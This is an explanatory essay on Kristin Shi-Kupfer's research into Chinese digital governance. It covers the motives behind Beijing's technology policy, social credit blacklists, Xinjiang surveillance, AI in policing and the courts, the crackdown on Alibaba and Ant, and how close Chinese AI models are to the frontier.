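# Kristin Shi-Kupfer on AI governance and digital control in China

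## Who Kristin Shi-Kupfer is and how the work explains Beijing's digital policy

Kristin Shi-Kupfer is professor of sinology, the study of China, at the University of Trier in Germany. She studies digital politics in China, including what the government does with data, software and artificial intelligence (AI), and what people in China say about it online. She came to the subject through journalism and the study of religion. The profile *Kristin Shi-Kupfer* from the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, gives the main dates. From 2007 to 2011 she reported from Beijing for German-language media, including the Austrian magazine Profil and the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Her doctoral thesis, at the Ruhr University Bochum, was about spiritual and religious groups in China after 1978. From 2013 until September 2020 she headed research on politics and society at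 MERICS. She then became a professor in Trier and remains a senior associate fellow at MERICS.

In its tenth-anniversary text, *Getting China right*, MERICS calls itself Europe's largest research institute on contemporary China. MERICS says the German foundation Stiftung Mercator was its only funder from 2013 to 2018, after which it began to look for other money. By 2024 the foundation's share had fallen to 52.6 percent of a budget of just under 4 million euros, according to MERICS's *Transparency* page. The other funders include German ministries, the European Commission, two British government departments and 24 private-sector members. MERICS says that clients and members have no influence on its results, but a good part of its money comes from governments that make China policy and are also its intended readers.

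On 22 March 2021 the Chinese Foreign Ministry announced sanctions on ten people and four institutions in Europe. MERICS (2021) confirmed that it was one of the four and rejected the allegations. The *Statement by European Research Institute Directors* (2021), published by the Berlin institute SWP, called the sanctions retaliation for EU sanctions on officials accused of human rights abuses in Xinjiang, a region in north-western China. *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021), in Times Higher Education, reported that MERICS scholars could no longer visit China. In April 2025 Beijing lifted the sanctions on members of the European Parliament, but *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025), in Table.Media, noted that the restrictions on MERICS continued. Shi-Kupfer had left the MERICS staff six months before the institute was sanctioned,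 and her main study of digital policy appeared two years before the sanctions, so they cannot explain its critical tone.

Her publications, most of which appear on the University of Trier's page *Prof. Dr. Kristin Shi-Kupfer*, differ widely in kind and do not all deserve the same weight.

- The policy studies address governments and companies, and Shi-Kupfer wrote them with others. *Ideas and Ideologies Competing for China's Political Future* (October 2017, with Mareike Ohlberg and others) is about political debate on the Chinese internet. *China's Digital Rise* (April 2019, with Mareike Ohlberg) contains the general explanation of Beijing's policy. (The university's list dates it to April 2020, a year too late.) A report in German on China's platform economy followed in May 2020, with Rebecca Arcesati and others.
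- The academic papers include a German article of 2019, in the journal *Totalitarismus und Demokratie*, on how government and population compete for influence in social media. A paper of 2021 with Yishu Mao, in *AI & Society*, examines what Chinese internet users write about the ethics of AI.
- *Digit@l China* (2023) is a short general book in German, 144 pages long. Its publisher presents it as the first comprehensive study of China's software developers, activists, bloggers and hackers.
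- Essays in the magazine *Internationale Politik* and interviews with newspapers and broadcasters give Shi-Kupfer's judgement on current events, usually without the evidence behind it.

From 2022 to 2025 she was also managing editor of the University of Trier's *China Spectrum*, a joint project with MERICS that followed debates inside China beyond the official line.

### A study for the European Commission

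*China's Digital Rise* grew out of a paper that the European Commission's European Political Strategy Centre commissioned in autumn 2018. That October, MERICS held a workshop with experts from government, industry and think tanks on how China would affect Europe's digital environment by 2030. The published study cites Chinese plans and laws, press reports and consultancies' estimates, but contains no interviews with the officials who make the policy. Much of it is advice to Europe. It is therefore probably better on what Beijing has announced, and on what could go wrong for Europeans, than on how Chinese officials argue among themselves.

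Three colleagues at MERICS also contributed research and drafted parts of the paper, so individual sentences can't safely be credited to Shi-Kupfer alone. Speaking for herself in a podcast summarized by MERICS (2019), she said that Beijing sees digitization as a chance to upgrade industry, increase social control and lead the world in digital technology. She also called China's digital ambitions mainly state-driven, though they depend on close cooperation between party, state and private companies.

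The actor in this account is the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government organs it directs, taken as one system. The term fits because party bodies coordinate the government ministries for areas such as industry, science and public security. Shortly before the study appeared, the party raised two of these party bodies, one for cyberspace and one for military-civilian integration, to the rank of central commissions, which gave them more power to push policy through.

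### Four motives

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg give several reasons for the policy, with a special place for economic growth. The party's legitimacy, they write, rests heavily on economic performance, and stagnation would endanger its grip on power. They treat this as a premise and cite nothing for it. If it is true, it follows easily enough that China has to stop being the "workshop of the world" and move to more advanced products, using digital technology to do so. Two 2015 programmes had this aim. Made in China 2025 laid out a digital overhaul of ten core industries, and Internet Plus promoted cloud computing and big data in farming, manufacturing and services, partly to create jobs for graduates.

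The second motive is self-reliance. In 2018 a temporary American export ban forced ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, to halt major operations because it depended on American chips. The military also has an interest in self-reliance. Since 2014 a national strategy of civil-military integration has required civilian and military institutions to share more information and resources, so that the armed forces can benefit from what private companies invent. China's satellite navigation system, Beidou, frees drivers, shipping firms and the People's Liberation Army from dependence on the American GPS.

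Beijing also wants influence abroad, partly for prestige. Official party history holds that China led the world in science for centuries, until industrial Europe overtook and humiliated it, and a technological revolution offers the chance to put that right. Influence also has a practical benefit, because a country that writes the technical standards for a new industry does not have to adapt its products to anyone else's. By 2019 Chinese representatives ran 64 of the 249 secretariats of technical committees at the International Organization for Standardization. The government was also promoting Chinese cables, data centres and online trade in other countries under the label "Digital Silk Road".

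The last motive is digital control, meaning the use of data, software and rules for online services to monitor people and companies and steer what they do. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg divide it into two aims. The party-state wants to keep foreigners away from critical infrastructure and data, and to use large collections of data to make companies and citizens comply with its rules. The second aim includes the surveillance in Xinjiang and social credit, a set of programmes that reward or punish people and companies according to how well they follow the rules.

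Often one measure serves several of these motives. By keeping foreign competitors out, the government gave Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, the three big Chinese internet companies of the time, room to grow. It also ended up with domestic companies that it could steer. Smart cities are perhaps the neatest example in the study. These are projects that connect sensors, cameras and city databases to manage traffic, waste or policing. The same equipment improves public services and extends surveillance, and Huawei, China's largest maker of network equipment, can then offer it to Duisburg or Belgrade. The consultancy Deloitte counted about 500 such projects in China in 2018, half of the world's total. (Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg add that the surveillance was less sophisticated than some reports suggested.)

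### Where the motives conflict

In the study's summary, the two authors also list challenges that "could derail its ambitions". The first internal challenge they name is conflicting goals and interests.

Beijing's blockchain policy shows its goals of growth and control in conflict. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator controls it. President Xi Jinping called it a breakthrough technology in May 2018, and local authorities in the eight biggest centres had set aside 3.57 billion dollars for projects since 2016. Yet in 2017 the government had banned international cryptocurrencies, the best-known use of the technology, fearing they would destabilize the financial system. In February 2019 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content and data, told blockchain companies to register their users and hand over data on request.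 The government was thus imposing central control on a decentralized technology that it was also funding. Companies held back and waited for the policy to settle. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg think central control could also make the algorithms less robust.

Self-reliance also conflicts with growth. State-owned enterprises and the National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning body, leaned towards doing without foreigners, while newer industries wanted foreign partners, capital and ideas. AI companies had good reason to side with the newer industries because they bought their chips abroad and the big Chinese firms had research centres in Silicon Valley.

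A less obvious conflict is between control at home and influence abroad. China's National Intelligence Law obliges companies to cooperate with the authorities. Huawei insisted that the law does not force it to help Chinese intelligence, but Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg report that many experts thought it could hardly refuse. By 2019 the United States, Australia and New Zealand had shut out Huawei and ZTE, and the British operator BT was removing Huawei equipment from its networks. The party-state's hold over Chinese companies is useful to Beijing but hurts those companies abroad. The rules that keep data in China also hurt them, because a Chinese company that wants customers elsewhere has to satisfy several data regimes at once.

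Ordinary bureaucratic rivalry adds to these problems. Chinese authorities do not like to share data with each other, and private companies do not like to share it with the authorities. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg still did not expect Beijing to give up. They write that China's leaders treat technological leadership as a political project with nationalist and ideological meaning. Their account predicts that Beijing will persist stubbornly, but with many stops, reversals and piecemeal fixes.

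### Why ideology counts as cyber security

In Europe, cyber security mostly means protecting networks, devices and data against intruders and breakdowns. Official Chinese usage also covers ideological and political threats, so an essay that undermines the party line can be a security problem, just like a virus in a power station.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg say only briefly that maintaining control is a key driver of the policy. The rest of their argument suggests that security here includes protecting the party's rule as well as the machines, so anything that could weaken that rule counts as a threat, whether it is malicious code or an opinion. Foreign technology also counts as a threat. Chinese experts complained that American dominance in setting internet standards had harmed both China's own industry and its cyber security.

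Responsibilities within government follow this wide definition of security. The CAC may review products used in critical infrastructure, including their source code. The Cyber Security Law, in force since June 2017, defines critical infrastructure so broadly that it could include almost any industry. In September 2017 the CAC also made administrators of private chat groups liable for what members write. Readers therefore cannot tell from the word "security" alone whether the drafters of a Chinese rule had hackers, foreign suppliers or critics of the party in mind.

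### What would count against the explanation

An account with four motives risks explaining everything, because almost any measure will serve growth, self-reliance, influence or control. The control motive is especially easy to stretch. Shi-Kupfer gives an example in a newsletter introduction to *Beware the Authoritarian Biopolitics of the AI Age*, an essay by Tao Dongfeng, a liberal professor of literature who fears that AI will become a tool of totalitarian rule. She wonders why the essay was still accessible on the Chinese internet and suggests that the authorities may want to watch how people react to it. She may well be right, and she also credits Tao's skill at staying just inside the limits. But if deleting the essay and leaving it up both count as control, no decision about it could be evidence against the theory.

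The leadership's priorities are clearest in decisions where it had to choose between goals. Official plans do not help much, because officials can promise prosperity, security and national greatness in the same paragraph without giving anything up.

The party faces decisions of this sort with the large internet companies, which bring growth but also hold power that it does not fully command. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg never rank the motives, but their premise about legitimacy implies that the leadership will hesitate before it does lasting harm to the economy. If the leadership accepts heavy economic losses for years merely to bring companies into line, with no emergency compelling it, then the premise is wrong or at least overstated, and a simpler theory, in which control comes first, would explain its policy better.

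Social credit and Xinjiang are tests of the claim about conflicting interests. If that claim is right, the systems should be patchy, with agencies keeping their data to themselves and cities acting independently. A single nationwide system that works as planned would refute it. The party's desire for control and obedience would also be less necessary as an explanation if the blacklists and scores turned out to deal almost entirely with unpaid debts and unsafe products, which regulators handle in many countries.

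Shi-Kupfer's description of the policy as mainly state-driven may not fully explain the rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide what each user of an online service sees, and for generative AI, which produces text and images on request. Users, parents and delivery workers have their own complaints about algorithms. If these complaints explain the content and timing of the rules better than the party's interests do, her explanation leaves out something important.

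## Social credit and surveillance in Xinjiang

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg wrote in 2019 that much of China's social credit system did not exist yet. They therefore rejected the 2020 start date in foreign press reports, which often gave the impression that one integrated system would rate every person in China from that year. They did write that the government meant to give every person and company a score, drawing on data from many sources.

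The social credit system identifies individuals by their national identity card number and companies by an 18-digit code. Officials can use these numbers to combine different agencies' records on a person or company, and then treat those with good and bad records differently. The rules they want to enforce include environmental and intellectual property law, but also political rules. An international airline, for instance, could get into trouble for how it refers to Taiwan.

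By April 2019 the government had introduced the numbers and several national blacklists, which are official lists of people or companies that have broken a given rule. It had also begun to pool data from its own agencies. More than 40 local pilot projects were under way, and some cities gave residents a general score. Companies also ran their own scores. The best known, Sesame Credit, was run by an Alibaba subsidiary and was voluntary. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg reported that there were no nationwide scores for individuals. Companies had official scores only in certain fields, such as tax and customs.

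The two authors thought this could change if Beijing overcame the reluctance of agencies and companies to share data. Once linked, the parts might become a powerful way to steer behaviour, especially if the government added surveillance data like those from Xinjiang. They also warned Europeans that the authorities would keep files on EU citizens living in China for long periods, and could use the records of foreign companies and NGOs to make them comply with Chinese censorship. They admitted that some parts of social credit resemble German credit ratings or Dutch checks on welfare abuse, but the general ratings in the local pilots went far beyond what European law would allow.

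### How a debtor gets on and off a blacklist

Most entries on the blacklists concern debtors. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a MERICS paper by Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee, updated in May 2022, explains how the lists work.

A court can add people to its list of judgment defaulters if they are able to pay what it has ordered but refuse. For example, it could list a shop owner who has the money to pay a supplier but ignores a court order to do so. The list is public because the authorities want to shame defaulters and deter others.

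Several authorities now impose restrictions on the same person at once, whereas in the past the penalty would have come from that one court. When the owner tries to book a flight, the booking fails because the owner's identity number is on the list. The owner is also barred from high-speed trains and certain classes of hotel.

To get off the list, the owner must complete what officials call credit repair, which here mainly means paying the debt. Some entries on China's blacklists lapse after a set time, but serious offenders can stay on a list indefinitely. Legal safeguards against wrongful penalties, such as being listed by mistake, were still poor when MERICS examined them.

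The procedure needs only a list and an identity number, not AI, and it never gives the owner a score. It can still be harsh. One unpaid sum of about 600 yuan, less than 100 dollars, led to the same blacklist as defaults on loans of more than a billion. Some public schools went beyond the rules by refusing places to children whose parents were on the debtors' list.

### No score for everyone

MERICS found that the government was building files that record whether people and companies obey the law. A single score for individuals was not coming and had not been part of the original plan. Some cities had scores, but these worked rather like an airline's loyalty programme, with small rewards for people who chose to join. The central authorities had banned punishments for low scores. About 15 percent of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu, and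 fewer used it regularly. Officials in Weihai left jaywalking out of their score. Suzhou never carried out a plan to lower video gamers' scores with the help of gaming platforms.

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg were wrong about the government's intentions for the best-known feature of social credit, a national score for individuals, though their table correctly showed that no such score existed. Their mistake was understandable because several cities were testing individual ratings at the time.

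Much of the rest of their account still holds, above all the point about fragmentation. By 2021, 47 institutions were helping to shape the system, some with conflicting aims. Only 10 to 25 percent of the records in various specialized blacklist databases reached the central ones. Some model cities, chosen by the government as national test beds, published their data as spreadsheets or even as images. One would expect this if conflicting interests inside the party-state hold its plans back. The account of private companies needs correcting, however. The 2019 study assumed that the government would need their data, but officials feared side effects and a public backlash, so they shut the technology companies out of the official system.

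The figures give less support to the idea that a desire for political control drives the whole policy. In the 28 model cities, the blacklists contained just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5 percent of the population. Between 70 and 90 percent of the entries concerned judgment defaulters, and ordinary debt enforcement is enough to explain those entries.

But social credit is used to enforce every law, including the repressive ones, and local officials can stretch it further. In Inner Mongolia, authorities threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of schools that taught in Mandarin. The city of Anqing blacklisted someone for "causing panic" with a video of an ambulance collecting a suspected Covid-19 patient. A motive of control explains these cases well, but it hardly explains why ordinary debtors are blacklisted. MERICS also found that political surveillance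 is mostly carried out through other, more secretive systems, so the merger with Xinjiang's surveillance data, raised as a concern in the 2019 study, looks less likely.

In May 2022 the social credit system was still changing. The government was drafting a Social Credit Law and had made common terms and standards its priority up to 2025. MERICS expected the work to take longer, partly because the State Council, China's cabinet, wanted to leave local governments some freedom.

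### What Chinese students thought

*What Do Young Chinese Think about Social Credit?* (Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg 2020) found more mixed views of social credit than an early survey by Genia Kostka of the Freie Universität Berlin. Kostka's survey put approval at about 80 percent, which seemed to support what outsiders often assume, that people in China do not mind being watched. Between December 2018 and April 2019, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg asked 215 students at three universities in mainland China about four measures, all taken from real pilots. They put the same questions to 227 students in Germany and 61 in Taiwan.

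Between 41 and 57 percent of the mainland students approved of each measure. In Germany, no measure got more than 19 percent approval. The mainland students gave the most support to automatic fines for traffic offenders whom cameras recognize. They gave the least to playing a recording to anyone who phones a debtor, asking the caller to urge the debtor to pay.

The researchers then listed possible benefits and dangers of social credit and asked again about one measure, a general score that determines, for example, who may book a high-speed train. Approval among the mainland students fell from 53 to 29 percent. Rieger and colleagues think censorship and one-sided reporting had kept the students from learning about the drawbacks.

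People who live under surveillance may not say what they think in any survey, even an anonymous online one like this. If the students were holding back, real support for a general score was probably below 53 percent from the start. They can't have held back entirely, because they named government surveillance as one of their greatest worries and many withdrew their approval in the course of the questionnaire. The sample is a bigger problem, because students at three universities do not represent the whole country, and Kostka had found the highest approval among older and wealthier city dwellers.

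### Policing in Xinjiang

The police in Xinjiang use separate, far more intrusive systems. Most of China's roughly 12 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people, live in the region. Drinhausen and Lee report in *The CCP in 2021* that the authorities forced people to install spyware on their phones and monitored the devices continuously. Officials and other public employees use apps to enter what they learn about people into several databases. The most important is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information about members of ethnic and religious minorities. The police use it to find behaviour that departs from state norms. According to Drinhausen and Lee, the technology has contributed to the detention of more than a million people outside the legal system since 2016.

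Much of the work in China's surveillance programmes is manual, and Drinhausen and Lee found that the level of automation often remained low. Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The party's AI*, a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), write that early versions of the software platform in Xinjiang wrongly marked some people as high risk. The police had orders to follow the platform without question.

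### Do police data improve commercial AI?

Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg call Xinjiang a testing ground for AI because facial recognition improves when developers train it on more images, and the cameras in Xinjiang supply a great many. They name no company or product that improved in this way.

The economists Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) tested the mechanism for China as a whole in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*. They identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and linked them to government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and to the official register of new software. A firm that works for the police may be able to train its algorithms on police video. They examined whether firms with access to more video went on to make more software for ordinary customers, such as shops.

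They could not observe the video itself, so they counted the high-resolution cameras per inhabitant that local authorities had bought before each contract. If the figure was above the median, they called the contract data-rich, and otherwise data-scarce. They then looked at how each firm's output changed after its first police contract:

effect of richer data = change at firms with data-rich contracts − change at firms with data-scarce contracts

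They looked at changes, which removed the effect of lasting differences between firms, such as size. They also compared police contracts only with other police contracts, which removed the effect of benefits that any such contract brings, such as income and prestige.

Three years after a data-scarce contract, firms had released about 5.8 more commercial products than in the half-year before it, after adjusting for the general trend. Firms with data-rich contracts had released about 7.7 more. The difference of 1.9 products equals 20.2 percent of firms' output before their contracts. Output in the two groups had moved in parallel until the contracts. The result also held when the economists excluded contracts with Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections might matter most.

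This is good evidence that police data help Chinese AI firms, but much weaker evidence about Xinjiang. Beraja and colleagues give no separate result for the region. They use only contracts with prefectures, the level of government below the province, but in Xinjiang the regional government itself issued almost 40 percent of the police contracts for AI. The economists also counted products rather than measuring how accurately the algorithms recognize faces, although they found an increase in video software, which needs the most data.

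A second study, *AI-tocracy* (2023), deals more directly with political repression. Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 9,267 reports of protests and other unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, and found that local police bought more facial recognition after unrest. Two years after winning a first police contract following unrest, firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 percent. Some of the extra software was for commercial customers. The 48.6 percent measures the effect of the whole contract, so it is not comparable with the 20.2 percent for richer data. *AI-tocracy* does not claim that repression is the main source of China's success in AI.

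Both results support the idea that one measure can serve several of Beijing's motives, since spending on control also brings some growth, but they do not show that anyone planned this. The term "testing ground" suggests a deliberate experiment, but the contracts would look the same if better commercial software were only a side effect.

The label fits police methods better than it fits algorithms. Ryan and colleagues write that the most intrusive forms of surveillance began in Xinjiang and then spread to areas where the country's Han Chinese majority lives.

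### Newer AI in policing and the courts

Since 2023, Chinese police and courts have begun adding large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots, to their systems. Ryan and colleagues draw their evidence mostly from tenders, state media and police announcements. They warn that officials and suppliers both have reason to exaggerate what the systems can do. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for their report.

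Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, commissioned a system in 2023 to search camera images for illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when crowds gather. Baidu won the contract to build the system, which can pass alarms up to the district's control centre, the "City Brain". Western media reported in 2021 that the centre had access to at least 290,000 cameras. In 2025 many police bureaus announced they had connected the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their systems. One county bureau in Gansu province said its platform could analyse suspects' movements and vehicle features.

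The best-documented example in the courts is Shanghai's 206 System, which the voice-recognition company iFlyTek developed and the city launched in 2019. It checks evidence and estimates how dangerous a suspect is, and prosecutors and judges can use the estimate when deciding on arrests and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access found that decisions on arrest and bail drew on more than 50 factors, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants what the system recommended but did not fully disclose the data and model behind it.

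Another Shanghai system recommends whether to prosecute and what sentence to seek. A prosecutor who wants to be more lenient than the recommendation has to explain why and send a form to a superior for approval. The Supreme People's Court has said that AI will never make rulings, but prosecutors will probably depart from recommendations less often if they have to justify doing so. The effect on verdicts may be small, because Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024 and the conviction rate was already 99.7 percent. The software could have more effect on arrests, bail and the length of sentences.

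### The counter-terrorism argument

Beijing justifies the surveillance in Xinjiang as protection against terrorists. All states watch people for public safety, and a government that ignored a real danger of attacks would fail its citizens. But the police in Xinjiang collect data on people for belonging to a minority, and search it for unusual behaviour in general, not only signs of a planned attack. The detentions take place outside the legal system, so a person whom the software wrongly marks as dangerous cannot appeal to a court. Ryan and colleagues note that the UN and human rights groups have condemned arbitrary detention, torture and forced assimilation in the region.

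Official projects have also moved well beyond terrorism to other problems that fall under the state's broad definition of security. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops language models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle these languages too poorly for surveillance, and there are too few speakers to make better models profitable, so the work depends on state funding rather than commercial growth. The laboratory aims to follow public opinion in all four languages because, according to its website, people with ulterior motives spread false information online to undermine ethnic unity.

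## Internet companies from state support to crackdown

Alibaba and Tencent are China's best-known platform companies, large internet firms whose services connect many users, sellers or workers. Both are private and grew on commercial demand, but the party-state also helped them grow. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg describe how it kept the means to steer them.

The government kept out foreign rivals of Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and let the three companies list their shares abroad and raise foreign capital. At home, officials followed the unofficial slogan "First develop, then regulate", enforcing rules late or loosely and granting special exemptions. By 2017 China accounted for 42 percent of the world's online trade. As online trade grew, sellers and delivery services competed by cutting prices, product quality and working conditions, and many small vendors sold counterfeits.

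The government gave selected companies extra support. It named some of them to a "national team", licensed them to test credit scores such as Sesame Credit, and hired them to develop digital identity cards. It gave them easier access to bank loans and public contracts, and shared user data with them so that they could improve their algorithms. A company that depends partly on such favours has good reason to cooperate with the government even when no law requires it. Lax enforcement also gives officials power over companies, because they can later punish a company for breaking a rule they had let it ignore.

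The party also sets up committees inside the companies, presses firms to support projects such as the Belt and Road Initiative (China's programme of investment abroad), and brings entrepreneurs into political institutions. Johnson, in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, finds that Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant each have complex party organizations. He regards the party's disciplinary commission, which investigates corruption and political disloyalty, as its main means of influencing business. The authorities also place cybersecurity police units in major internet companies, according to Human Rights Watch (2021).

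Finally, the government buys "special management shares", which make up only 1 to 2 percent of a listed company. An ordinary holding of that size would hardly count in a shareholders' vote. Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg do not explain what rights come with the shares. In a later legal study, *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, Cheng and Lim (2025) found that the state usually holds minority stakes in AI companies but still influences their strategy through board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges that ordinary shares lack. The founders often continue to run the business day to day.

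The 2019 study lists these means of influence in a table but gives few cases of their use. It doesn't show how often officials use each one, or whether a company ever changed its plans as a result.

A law on online trade that took effect in January 2019 made platforms liable for counterfeits that other vendors sold on their sites. According to the study, foreign experts who had helped to draft the law reported that officials were very worried about the administrative structures some companies had built for themselves. Alibaba had separate customs arrangements and even its own security guards. This account is second-hand, but it shows that officials were worried about Alibaba's independence well before they moved against the company.

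### Alibaba and Ant

Jack Ma founded Alibaba in an apartment in Hangzhou in 1999 and later played a major part in launching Ant, which runs the payment service Alipay. In late October 2020, Ma criticized China's financial regulation in a public speech. Regulators summoned him to a meeting and on 3 November halted Ant's share offering, days before trading was due to begin. Hofman (2021) values the offering at 37 billion dollars, which would have made it the largest in history at the time.

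The regulators also had a financial reason to intervene. Ant arranged loans but kept only about 2 percent of them on its own books, TechCentral reported, while banks and investors funded the rest. Ant put up about 20 yuan of a 1,000-yuan loan, and the regulators' proposed rules would have required at least 300. A lender that stands to lose only 20 yuan has little reason to check whether the borrower can repay, so a regulator in almost any country might have objected.

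In April 2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces competition law, fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about 2.8 billion dollars) under the Anti-Monopoly Law for abusing its dominant position. Since 2015, Alibaba had pressed merchants not to sell on rival platforms. The fine was 4 percent of Alibaba's 2019 sales in China, and the law allowed up to 10 percent.

By October 2021, investors' fears had cut the market value of Chinese technology companies by more than 1.3 trillion dollars, according to The Star's *China tightens political control of Internet giants* (2021). In the same period, the CAC was drafting its rules for recommendation algorithms.

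The pressure eased in January 2023, when Ma gave up control of Ant. The China Project's *Jack Ma will no longer pull the strings at Ant* (2023) reported that Ma's controlling stake would fall from over 50 percent to 6.2 percent, and described this as a sign that the crackdown was ending. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 8.7 percent that day.

### Why the party-state turned on the companies

Many accounts start with Ma's speech and an offended leadership. A commentary from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, calls these explanations true as far as they go but highly incomplete. It argues that "rectification" is a better word than "crackdown" because officials had permanently changed their approach to large technology companies. The German Rosa Luxemburg Foundation also sees a long-term strategy, and warns against lumping together measures that different authorities took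 against different companies. Collier, who wrote a book on the campaign, puts more weight on power. In his reading, the influence of technology entrepreneurs had come to look like a threat to the party.

The Alibaba case supports both kinds of explanation. The lending rules and the competition case dealt with real problems. But the merchants' complaint was years old by the time of the fine, and concern about risky loans does not explain why regulators waited until the last days before Ant's listing to act. Officials tolerated both practices while the companies were growing and enforced the rules once Alibaba and Ant were powerful.

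The crackdown also tests the premise that the party needs growth too much to do lasting harm to the economy. The loss of 1.3 trillion dollars is weaker evidence against this premise than it appears, because it measures a fall in what investors thought the companies were worth, and the companies stayed in business. Ant's loans also gave the government an economic reason to act, and it relented after about two years. The crackdown therefore does not refute the premise, though the leadership was evidently willing to accept greater losses for control than many investors had expected.

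### What Shi-Kupfer has said about it

Shi-Kupfer's own judgement on the crackdown is harder to establish. According to the publisher's description, her 2023 book *Digit@l China* covers how Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent cope with "overweening state power", though "overweening" may be the publisher's word rather than hers. The description includes the question of how much China's main digital players depend on the state, but not her answer, and there is no mention of Ant or the fine.

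A July 2021 interview with Shi-Kupfer appeared in Mayer-Kuckuk's newsletter *Shi-Kupfer interview + Weak emissions trading*, which also reported that the CAC had just ordered the ride-hailing company Didi out of China's app stores, soon after Didi had raised 4.4 billion dollars in New York. The interviewer asked mainly about Xinjiang and not about the crackdown, but Shi-Kupfer said that representatives of companies such as Alibaba and Huawei had admitted that being Chinese was not always an advantage abroad. Xi Jinping had to take such interests into account, she said, and was not as all-powerful as many people believe. She also warned that new laws, including one on data security, had extended the government's reach into companies and institutions abroad, and that businesses would find the consequences increasingly hard to predict.

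These remarks fit the 2019 study, in which companies have their own interests and some political influence. They do not show whether she thought the crackdown was justified or whether it changed her views.

### How much the state depends on the companies

In the 2019 study, influence runs mostly from the state to the companies. Stockmann and Luo (2025) argue in *Governing Digital China* that the companies also influence the state, and that Tencent, Sina, Baidu and Alibaba have become its consultants and insiders. They call this arrangement "popular corporatism" because ordinary users also have a say in it.

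*New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with the political scientists Stockmann and Luo, describes how companies and users influence digital governance. Government offices have become clients of the large companies. An office that wants to present the party's achievements in Fujian province online, for example, asks Tencent or Sina how to do it, and the companies' staff shape the result because they have the data and the expertise. Stockmann and Luo found that the average user would like less censorship and takes steps to protect personal data. If a platform becomes too restrictive, some users move to another, and companies sometimes respond to this pressure. Luo compares the system to a car with the government at the wheel and companies and citizens as passengers who comment on the route.

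The evidence includes a nationally representative, face-to-face survey with questions about political trust. Stockmann says nobody could do such a survey in China today. But the researchers collected their data before or up to the Covid-19 pandemic, and the book has only a few remarks on the years after it. The book is therefore good evidence of how the partnership worked while the government was still indulgent, but much weaker evidence of what remained after the crackdown. Stockmann says control still loosens and tightens under Xi, but within a narrower range than under his predecessor, Hu Jintao.

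Cheng and Lim reach a similar view from company charters, procurement contracts and policy documents. They argue that the state's approach to AI companies is collaborative and "not necessarily autocratic". Local governments mostly use subsidies, tax breaks and grants to align companies with national plans, and the companies help shape the rules.

They also question how much the companies gain from government data. Contracts and regulations restrict how suppliers may use it, so many companies train their systems on public, synthetic or in-house data instead. This counts against the 2019 study's entry on shared user data. The argument is harder to reconcile with the finding by Beraja and colleagues that companies released more commercial software after police contracts that probably gave them more video. Perhaps engineers learn from working with police video even if the contract forbids them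 to take it away.

Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents do not show every channel of state influence. A procurement contract, for example, would not usually mention party committees or private warnings. Subsidies and minority stakes also cannot settle whether the relationship is autocratic, because they are part of ordinary business when both sides want roughly the same thing. A stronger test is what happens when a company refuses a state demand. Human Rights Watch argues that Chinese technology executives have little ability to object, since they cannot rely on the courts to protect them.

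A 2024 thesis by Wieprecht attributes Alibaba's rise to its skill at negotiating with a state whose levels compete for power. That skill did not save Ant's public offering. The party-state needs companies like Ant to run payments for hundreds of millions of people, but it does not need any particular owner, and Alipay kept operating after Ma lost control of Ant.

### Did tighter control hold back innovation?

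Shi-Kupfer and Ohlberg warned in 2019 that the tightening of party control over private companies "may ultimately hamper innovation". The crackdown seemed likely to prove them right. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, interviewed in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, says it badly damaged investors' confidence and greatly reduced the flow of capital. In her view it also failed to encourage new competitors and seems to have strengthened the established companies. Hofman feared in 2021 that Beijing's attempt to move the industry from the consumer internet to "hard tech", such as chips, would weaken the entrepreneurial energy behind its success.

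Chinese AI has nevertheless done well since. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models, which anyone can download, took to match the scores of the best proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group that uses its own index, puts the average lag of the best open-weight models since January 2026 at four months. Lind (2025), in *Autocracy 2.0*, rejects the general claim that authoritarian institutions smother innovation, and a three-month lag is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim.

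Kimi's success does not refute the milder warning of 2019, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without the crackdown. The campaign hit online trade, payments and ride-hailing, while AI remained a national priority with generous state support. Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, was founded only in 2023, after the worst of the crackdown was over. Its success counts against Zhang's worry about new competitors, at least in AI, but is little evidence of how many companies were never founded in the sectors under attack. The remaining gap of three months does not prove that party control did harm either, since a shortage of chips alone could explain it. Dependence on foreign chips was already a key weakness of Chinese AI according to the 2019 study.

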